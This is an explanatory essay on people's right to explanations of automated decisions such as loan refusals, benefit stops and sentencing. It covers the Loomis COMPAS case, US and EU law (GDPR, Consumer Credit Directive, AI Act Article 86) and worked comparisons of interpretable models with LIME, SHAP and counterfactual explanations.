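Harm is a very wide notion. For decisions that restrict a person's autonomy, four narrower questions are easier to answer:

1. What does the person lose?
2. Can anyone undo the loss, and soon enough to matter?
3. What alternatives does the person have?
4. Did the person consent, knowing roughly what they were agreeing to and free to refuse?

The first question matters most, and the next two can make a moderate loss much more or less serious, so the answers can't be added into a score. Consent should count least, because people routinely agree to terms they cannot negotiate when they need something. Agreeing to let a lender assess an application also doesn't mean agreeing to whatever formula the lender uses.

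| Decision | What the person loses | Can anyone undo it? | Alternatives | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | An evening, at worst | Yes, at once | The rest of the catalogue | Yes, and the viewer can ignore it |
| Refused loan | Credit and whatever it would have paid for | Partly, by applying again | Other lenders, if they judge differently | To an assessment, hardly to the formula |
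| Stopped benefit | Money for food and rent | The money, but not always an eviction | Usually none | No real choice |
| Prison sentence | Liberty, and often a job and a home | Release, but not the time served | None | None |

A viewer needs no individual explanation of a film recommendation, though a general description of how the service chooses films might be useful. The answers could be quite different for other people the same system affects. If a music service's recommendations largely determine which musicians earn a living, a musician who suddenly disappears from them loses far more than any listener. The four questions are therefore worth asking about everyone a decision affects, including people who never use the system.

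The refused loan is the hardest case to classify. Ana might want 500 euros for a holiday or 15,000 for a car she needs to get to work. She may also have fewer alternatives than it seems. If ten lenders all buy the same score and use the same cutoff, she has in effect one chance. Her lender then owes her more than it would if other lenders judged her differently, even though its own decision is the same. At the least, she needs to know the main reasons for the refusal and the rule behind them.

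An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can pay the money back later, but by then someone who lives from one payment to the next may have missed the rent. The claimant should therefore get the explanation before the payment stops, with enough detail to correct a mistake in time. Indiana's "failure to cooperate" notices fell far short of this standard.

A prison sentence is the most severe of the four decisions on every question. The defendant needs to know which factors counted and how much, and to have a chance to test them before the judge decides. In the best-known case on the subject, the defendant got much less than this.

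### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included an assessment by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating in court and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

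Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how the tool had weighed the facts about him. He also objected that it judged him by what groups of similar people had done and considered his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used in the assessment, since it came from his own answers and public records. It also reasoned that the score had not decided the sentence. The trial judge had other grounds, including Loomis's record, and later stated that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. However, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that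 the scores rest on group data, and that studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The argument that Loomis could check his data is weak. Letting him do so is like showing Ana that the lender had her income and debt right while hiding the four-point deduction. The argument about other grounds is better, because a score that changed nothing does a person less harm. But a judge who doesn't know how a score is calculated can't easily tell how much weight it deserves, and the warnings give reasons to doubt the score without indicating how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

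Much of the ruling depends on a human judge having made the final decision. Laws that require explanations disagree about whether that should matter.

### Reasons for every refusal: US credit law

If Ana had applied for her loan in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it would have required the lender either to state its specific principal reasons for turning her down or to tell her that she could ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score would not have been enough. This is close to Robbins's position, since the duty attaches to the refusal, whether or not the lender used AI.

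The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied the rule to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they may not use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In 2023 it added that they cannot tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form if the real reason was something else, such as data about where a person shops. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

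The rule applies widely but requires little detail. The official commentary on the regulation doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Ana's letter could meet the standard by naming her income and her debts. She would learn what to work on, but not that she lost four extra points because the two interacted.

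### Decisions made "solely" by automation: the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers a much narrower set of decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in Dun & Bradstreet that it does, as BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recounts.

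The significance condition works roughly like the first question of the test above, and it excludes film recommendations. The word "solely" makes the right depend on how an organisation arranges its work, which has little to do with what the affected person stands to lose. A lender might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" after each refusal. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities rule out the crudest version of this by counting human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who does consider each case but nearly always follows the score is harder to classify.

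In 2023 the Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding the rule, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it didn't make any decisions, since it only supplied a number and the lender decided what to do with it. If the Court had accepted that, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender wouldn't have known the method and the agency wouldn't have had to disclose it.

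The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. Ana's case is at least as clear, because her lender applies a fixed cutoff of 40 to a score it buys. The scoring company's 34 therefore determined the outcome, and she can ask the company about its logic. It is less certain what "draws strongly" means for a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several.

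The GDPR also excludes a large part of criminal justice, which has its own EU directive, so a European case like Loomis's would have to start from that directive instead.

### Assessments that involve automation: the Consumer Credit Directive

For loans, newer EU legislation drops the word "solely". Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee takes the final decision. Ana can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. If the lender refuses her, it has to tell her about the automated processing.

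This fits the reasons for explaining decisions better. Ana has the same need to understand the refusal whether or not an employee looked at her file for two minutes. The duty also falls on the lender, so she doesn't first have to work out which company made the decision. The directive generally covers consumer credit up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages, though a mortgage usually has a larger effect on a person's life. Because the law is a directive, Ana would rely on her own country's version of the rules.

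### Listed uses: Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, combines the two approaches. It lists uses that legislators consider "high-risk" and gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on those uses. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs for recruitment, and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. The full list, in the Act's Annex III, also covers public benefits, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the legislators reached the same result as Robbins on that example.

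AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the Commission's official guide to the Act, gives the wording of the right. It applies to a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The right still applies if the deployer puts a human in charge of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they themselves consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

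However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical impact for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. That is probably correct for Ana, since the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive together cover most of what she needs. Article 86 matters more to someone like a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who has read an AI-generated ranking. Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover that decision because the recruiter exercised judgment, and no credit law applies.

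### Whether the 2026 amendment postponed Article 86

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date. Legislators responded with an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin.

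The amendment did not change the date on which Article 86 starts to apply. It keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, with one small exception, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The list of amendments goes from Article 77 straight to Article 95, and the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text marks no change to Article 86. In *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the law firm Steptoe also concludes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates. The date that Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers in a manual before the amendment (Sozialministerium, 2025) therefore still formally applies.

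It is much less clear whether anyone can use the right yet, partly because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. A lender could answer that a listed system is high-risk only under Article 6, which doesn't apply to those uses until December 2027 and exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

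The second reason is a rule for older systems, which the amendment rewrote. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, and the rule refers to the whole Act, not just to the postponed sections. Read literally, it exempts every listed system now in use from Article 86, perhaps permanently if the design stays the same. A court could reasonably accept or reject that reading. One reason to doubt it is that the starting date of August 2026 would then have almost no effect. Another is that the European Union's own explanation of the rule focuses on product requirements and certification and doesn't mention the rights of affected persons.

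Until one does, affected people would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone, and deployers would be unwise to assume that it has no force. The gap matters least to borrowers, who have other rights. For systems intended for public authorities, Article 111(2) sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If an official stops someone's benefit based on an existing system's output, that person may therefore have to wait almost four years for an undisputed right under the AI Act. Until then, they must rely on any duty to give reasons in national administrative law.

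## Choosing between a readable model and an explanation made afterwards

None of these laws requires a particular kind of model. A lender that owes Ana an explanation can score her with an interpretable model and show her how it works, or use an opaque model and explain her result afterwards. Engineers disagree about which is better when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models.

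Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the opaque model in every case, it would itself be an interpretable model, and the owner could use it instead. That is hard to dispute, though only testing can show how often and how badly a given explanation goes wrong. Rudin also argues that owners usually lose little or no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. Most of the disagreement is about this second claim.

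### The claim about accuracy

Rudin's claim mainly concerns tabular data in which each column stands for something recognisable, such as income or age. Rudin finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data when it is properly prepared.

People who can read a model can notice mistakes in the data and correct them. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included accounting data on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. This is one participant's account of one project, but it points to a benefit that comparing algorithms on fixed data cannot measure.

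Rudin's main example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release, a task for which US courts use COMPAS. This is the entire model:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
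- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005, a further rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the cases to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS relies on theorems that eliminate most of them without a test.

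*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, on records CORELS had not learned from, its lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two points between test sets, so this is a tie, and both were wrong about a third of the time.

The tie is weaker evidence for Rudin's claim than it appears. Experts designed COMPAS without a machine learning algorithm, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret tool was no better than a public one, but not that three rules can match the best trained model. Rudin does cite other work that found little difference between standard and interpretable methods on this task.

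The short list does have other advantages. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one error. With three entries, only about 3% will. The list is also easier to criticise. Eric Loomis complained that COMPAS considered his sex, but he could not find out how. A 19-year-old man with no record can see from the rule list that a woman of his age and history would have received the opposite prediction. But a readable list can still be unfair. Like COMPAS, this one wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black people than for white people.

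### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. For tabular data, builders have long used boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. CatBoost and XGBoost are popular versions. A newer type, the tabular foundation model, is a large neural network that has learned from many tables and can make predictions about a new one without further training.

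Interpretable models have improved too. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a separate curve for each input and can include terms for selected pairs of inputs. Anyone can plot the curves and read off what each input contributes. An EBM could represent Ana's formula well, with one curve each for income, years and debt, plus a pair term for the four-point deduction.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares all these types on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for some of them.

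| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (opaque boosted trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| XGBoost (opaque boosted trees) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| EBM (interpretable) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

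Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees. The EBM is within a point of CatBoost on three collections and two points behind on the fourth. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, does much worse, so judging interpretable models by the simplest one exaggerates how much performance is lost. Eisenberg and colleagues trained each model on at most 1,600 rows. A large lender has far more, which could widen or narrow the gaps.

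Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and misses. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. The paper's own interpretable method scored 0.634 on that second dataset, nearly matching XGBoost, but trailed by about 0.06 on a third.

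A builder can't easily tell in advance which kind of task it has. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, EBMs did slightly better than the other methods, whose results mostly overlapped. Features of the dataset, such as its size or the balance between the two outcomes, did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a lender should try several interpretable models before concluding that none is good enough. The study included no opaque models, so its results don't settle the dispute between Rudin and her critics.

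Combining models often gives the highest accuracy, but the result is harder to read. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 types of model on 51 datasets and found that a combination of different types beat every type used alone. So a builder who wants the last fraction of a point of accuracy will tend to choose a model Ana couldn't follow.

Some researchers try to build interpretable models that match the accuracy of foundation models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that turns each prediction into a weighted average of past cases and shows the weights. The method was 82.88% accurate on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the opaque original. Eisenberg and colleagues found a wider gap of 2.4 points when they used 181 datasets from the same collection and compared the method with a newer foundation model.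 Their method, TICL³, builds a separate linear formula for each case and came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2.

These hybrids are only partly interpretable. In TICL³, the foundation model selects the similar past cases and supplies the predictions that the formula imitates. Ana could check her formula's arithmetic, but she couldn't tell why her neighbour got a different one. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an input with a weight of zero may still have affected the result by influencing which cases the model selected. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know the lender's rule.

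### Text, images and large models

Rudin's argument is much weaker outside tabular data. *Transparent AI* suggests that interpretability may reduce accuracy more where there are very many inputs or subtle patterns to recognise. A photograph has millions of pixels, and no single pixel means anything in the way that income does. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that an equally good simple model can be very hard to find and in some cases may not exist. They consider this a pressing concern for large general-purpose models. Rudin replies that builders can make image models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, but such models are still much harder to read than a list of three rules.

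*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) accepts most of Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanations but thinks the remedy is out of date, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.) Leonelli proposes dividing the work between an LLM and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them. In a benefits case, the LLM would extract facts such as employment status, income and residency from the claimant's documents, and the network would derive a result from them. Experts would draw up the network beforehand, and a claimant could object to a particular link in it.

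The proposal still has an opaque step, in which a language model translates the claimant's words into variables. If a claimant writes that she "finished at the bakery in March" and the model records her as employed, the network will reason correctly from false information. The network can send the question back when facts conflict, but a plausible mistake may not conflict with anything. Leonelli describes this translation as an unsolved problem, and the paper proposes a design without testing it.

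Still, dividing the work seems right for many decisions that restrict autonomy. Benefit rules are already written down, so an agency doesn't need a language model to decide who is eligible, even if it uses one to read incoming mail. The agency can show the claimant the facts the model extracted and let her correct them before it applies the rules. This doesn't help when the evidence is a pattern in a scan or photograph, so the owner may have to rely on an explanation made afterwards.

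### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

Suppose now that Ana's formula is hidden, and the lender can only enter an applicant's details and see the score. Several methods can still produce an explanation. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple formula to the opaque model's behaviour around one case:

1. Create many variants of the case by changing its inputs at random.
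2. Run the opaque model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original case.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the results, so that the close variants count most.
5. Report the numbers in that formula as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the opaque model's score for variant z, g(z) is the simple formula's score, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on how many inputs the explanation may mention. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

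LIME's explanation therefore depends on what counts as near. If the neighbourhood around Ana is very small, every variant that matters earns less than 35,000 euros and owes more than 5,000. The four-point deduction applies to all of them, so it becomes part of the constant term. LIME's slopes are 1 point for each thousand euros of income, 2 for each year in the job and −1 for each thousand euros of debt. Ana is six points short. Earning 2,000 euros more would be enough, because the deduction ends once her income reaches 35,000, but she would conclude from the slopes that she needs 6,000 more.

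A wider neighbourhood gives a different answer. Five variants of Ana that differ only in income, from 32,000 to 36,000 euros, score 32, 33, 34, 39 and 40. If they are weighted equally, the best straight line through these points has a slope of 2.2 and reaches 40 at an income of 36,000, which happens to be correct. But it gives Ana's own score as 35.6 instead of 34. If the neighbourhood were much wider, the slope would fall back towards 1.

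Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model's output changes sharply close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and telling the user the result. In Ana's case this check would be falsely reassuring, because the narrow fit is perfect for the variants it covers, but she wants to move outside their range.

### SHAP: dividing up the result

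*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a form of feature attribution based on an idea from cooperative game theory. Babic and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, his ride costs 15 and adding Alice costs 5. Each rider's Shapley value is their average contribution across the two orders, which is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 dollars for Alice and 12.50 for Bob. Together, these make up the fare of 20.

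For a model, the inputs take the place of the passengers. Start with a comparison applicant and replace the inputs with Ana's one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Then average each input's effect over every possible order. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The fraction containing factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

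Suppose the average applicant earns 36,000 euros, has spent four years in the job and owes 4,000, for a score of 40. Lowering the income to Ana's 34,000 takes off 2 points if the debt is still 4,000. If the debt has already risen to 6,000, it takes off 6, because the deduction now applies. Going through the sets in the formula, income's share is

(1/3 × −2) + (1/6 × −2) + (1/6 × −6) + (1/3 × −6) = −4

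Debt also gets −4, by the same reasoning, and years in the job get +2. The shares add up to −6, the difference between Ana's 34 and the average applicant's 40. The shares for income and debt each include half of the four-point deduction.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up in this way, only one satisfies three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Roughly, the shares must add up to the result, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

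The proof doesn't determine whom to compare Ana with. If the lender compares her with a successful applicant who also earns 34,000 euros but has eight years in the job, owes 4,000 and scores 46, her shares are 0 for income, −6 for years and −6 for debt. Her time in the job now counts against her instead of for her, though her details and the formula are the same. A lender that reports Shapley values should therefore say who the comparison applicant is and why it chose that person.

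Exact values also take a lot of computation, because the number of sets to evaluate rises from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. Software usually approximates the values instead, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that the general-purpose version assumes the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Neither is true of Ana's formula if people with higher incomes also tend to borrow more. In one of the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, a prediction and its explanation took about 54 seconds with this version of SHAP, 15 seconds with LIME, and 0.03 seconds with TICL³, which already had its formula.

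### Counterfactual search: the smallest change that works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to compute counterfactual explanations. Given Ana's details x and a target score y′, the method looks for altered details x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the altered applicant's score is from the target, and d measures how far the altered applicant is from Ana. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

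For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each input's change by that input's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant is from the middle value, and adding up the results. A change then counts for less if applicants vary a lot on that input. With this measure, most inputs also tend to stay unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the typical deviation is 8,000 euros for income, two years for time in the job and 2,000 euros for debt. With λ at 0.001, making no change to Ana's details gives a loss of only 0.001 × 6² = 0.036, which is lower than any change would give, so the search suggests none. With λ at 1, making no change gives a loss of 36. Raising her income by 1,000 euros gives a score of 39 and a loss of 1 + 1/8 = 1.125, while raising it by 2,000 gives a score of 40 and a loss of 2/8 = 0.25. The resulting explanation is that she would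 have got the loan with 2,000 euros more income.

She could also reach 40 with a single other change, either 2,000 euros less debt (a distance of 1) or three more years in her job (a distance of 1.5). If debts varied more than incomes among applicants, the nearest change would be paying off debt instead. Wachter and colleagues advise giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something they cannot change.

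One of their experiments shows how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain squared distance, the search gave one student a counterfactual grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6, both impossible. After they adjusted the distance for how widely each input varies, the search changed the exam scores instead of the grades.

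The method also treats inputs as independent, which Wachter and colleagues defend because it avoids building a causal model. But if Ana stays in her job for three more years, her pay and debts will probably change too, and the lender may have changed its formula by then.

### Correct explanations that give different advice

Each method has now given Ana an explanation with correct arithmetic.

| Explanation | Result | What Ana might conclude |
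|---|---|---|
| LIME, very small neighbourhood | Slopes of 1 for income, 2 for years and −1 for debt | Earn 6,000 euros more, clear all her debt or wait three years |
| Shapley values against the average applicant | Income −4, years +2, debt −4 | Income and debt are the problem, and her time in the job is fine |
| Counterfactuals | 2,000 euros more income, 2,000 less debt or three more years | Make whichever change is easiest |

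The methods give different results because they measure different things. LIME shows how the score responds to small changes, SHAP compares Ana with someone else, and the counterfactuals show ways of reaching 40. If she wants to reapply, the counterfactuals are the most useful. Following the LIME result would also get her the loan, but she might give up when she sees that she needs 6,000 euros more. The Shapley values could mislead her into thinking that −4 means she should earn 4,000 more. Because they show that her years in the job already count in her favour, she might also overlook the option of waiting.

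None of the three counterfactuals mentions the four-point deduction, although they reflect it. Vredenburgh thinks people should be able to object to such a rule, but Ana would first have to work out that it exists. If she had the formula, she could see the rule immediately.

A lender that chooses the method for explaining a decision afterwards has some control over which reasons the explanation stresses. Depending on the method and the comparison used, it could truthfully stress an applicant's debts, her income or her short time in the job. Anyone who accepts such an explanation as meeting a legal duty should therefore ask who chose the method and the comparison, and whether the lender uses the same ones for every applicant.

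### What speaks for each choice

For a decision like Ana's, an interpretable model seems the better default. The data are tabular, the loss of accuracy compared with boosted trees is often small, and the affected person can see the rule itself. The main practical objection is the effort required. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of computing and specialist knowledge to build, and Billa and colleagues found that methods aiming for very compact models took significantly longer to train. But that effort is a weak reason to reject an interpretable model when it would decide thousands of loans.

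Accuracy is a more serious objection, because errors also hurt people. If an opaque model is two percentage points more accurate, it makes 200 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applicants, and some of those mistakes would have been wrongful refusals. A lender shouldn't dismiss that gain for the sake of a simpler formula. But it should have to measure the gain on its own applicants, since a foundation model's lead on hundreds of unrelated datasets is weak evidence of how well it will do on one lender's customers. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, adding complexity in steps and checking what each step gains.

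Rudin considers two rules. One would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The reporting rule is weaker but probably more workable, because a seller could escape the ban with an opaque model that was only slightly more accurate. The reporting rule would also give a regulator figures to check, provided the organisation had made a real effort with the alternatives.

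After-the-fact methods are most valuable to builders, who can follow up a suspicious explanation with further tests. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject and appeared almost entirely in the atheism messages. The researchers could not have discovered this from the accuracy figure alone. These methods are also often the only option for owners who work with images or who buy a model they cannot replace.

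If an owner uses an explanation made afterwards, the choice of method also matters legally. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scored ten methods on properties derived from the AI Act, such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. For Article 86, the right of affected persons to an explanation, SHAP scored highest at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, at 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with Shapley values, at 0.67. The same formula gives 0.67 for the counterfactual method DiCE and 0.40 for LIME, largely because LIME's explanations can change from one run to the next.

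These scores are a rough guide at best. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised them all by hand. They say that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, which few owners can compute for a large model. The comparison also leaves out interpretable models that make the prediction themselves, so it doesn't show whether SHAP on an opaque model serves Article 86 better than a formula like Ana's would. Nor does it measure whether the person can act on the explanation, which is where SHAP helped Ana least.

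An owner can also combine the two approaches, because counterfactual search works on readable models too. A lender with a readable formula could send Ana the rule, her figures and the three changes that would have brought her to 40. She would not have to work out the options herself, and she or a debt adviser could check each one against the formula.

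## Testing whether an explanation is true and informative

Ana can check an explanation against the formula only if the lender shows her the formula. Otherwise, someone with access to the model has to check it for her, looking for three separate properties. An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader, faithful if it matches what the model did, and informative if it adds to what the reader already learned about the model from the result.

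Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because she moves house too often. She might well believe this, although the formula doesn't use addresses. If the lender tells her only that 34 points is less than 40, the explanation is faithful but adds nothing to the letter, which already gave her the score and the cutoff. Asking applicants whether they find their explanations convincing measures plausibility, so good ratings are not evidence that the explanations are true.

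To judge whether an explanation is faithful, Sovrano and colleagues ask whether it names only inputs that influenced the result, leaves out only inputs that didn't, and covers the model's whole rationale. A letter that named all the right inputs but left out Ana's four-point deduction would fail the last test.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give an exact definition of informativeness. It starts with F, the set of models that the recipient considers possible. For Ana, F might contain every formula that uses income, debt and years in the job. Once she knows her score, she can rule out every formula that would have given her a different one. The explanation may let her rule out more. In symbols, with f as the real model and x₀ as Ana's details:

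F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict that also fit the explanation given at x₀

Suppose we draw a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, some set of results for that sample is possible under F_predict but impossible under F_explain. An uninformative explanation rules out no set of results that was possible before Ana read it.

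This is a weak condition, since an explanation passes even if it restricts the model only for people almost identical to Ana. Günther and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They prove that popular methods still fail it when the model may be arbitrarily complex.

One of their examples concerns gradients, which measure how much a score changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. If the lender uses a small decision tree, everyone within certain ranges gets the same score, so a graph of score against income looks like a flight of steps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change rarely takes anyone over an edge. Ana could conclude that her income doesn't matter, even if the next step begins at 36,000 euros. A zero gradient rules out only trees with an edge exactly at her own details, and the remaining trees can produce the same results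 as those trees for any sample of other applicants. The explanation is therefore true but uninformative, even though Ana knows that the tree is small.

For other combinations of method and model, knowing that the model is simple does help. The table gives the main results.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one of limited steepness | The steepness itself changes only gradually |
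| Exact Shapley values (SHAP) | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has at most a stated depth |
| If-then rule (Anchors) | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree has at most a stated depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth or any continuous function, if a nearer counterfactual may exist | No nearer one exists, or the tree has at most a stated depth |

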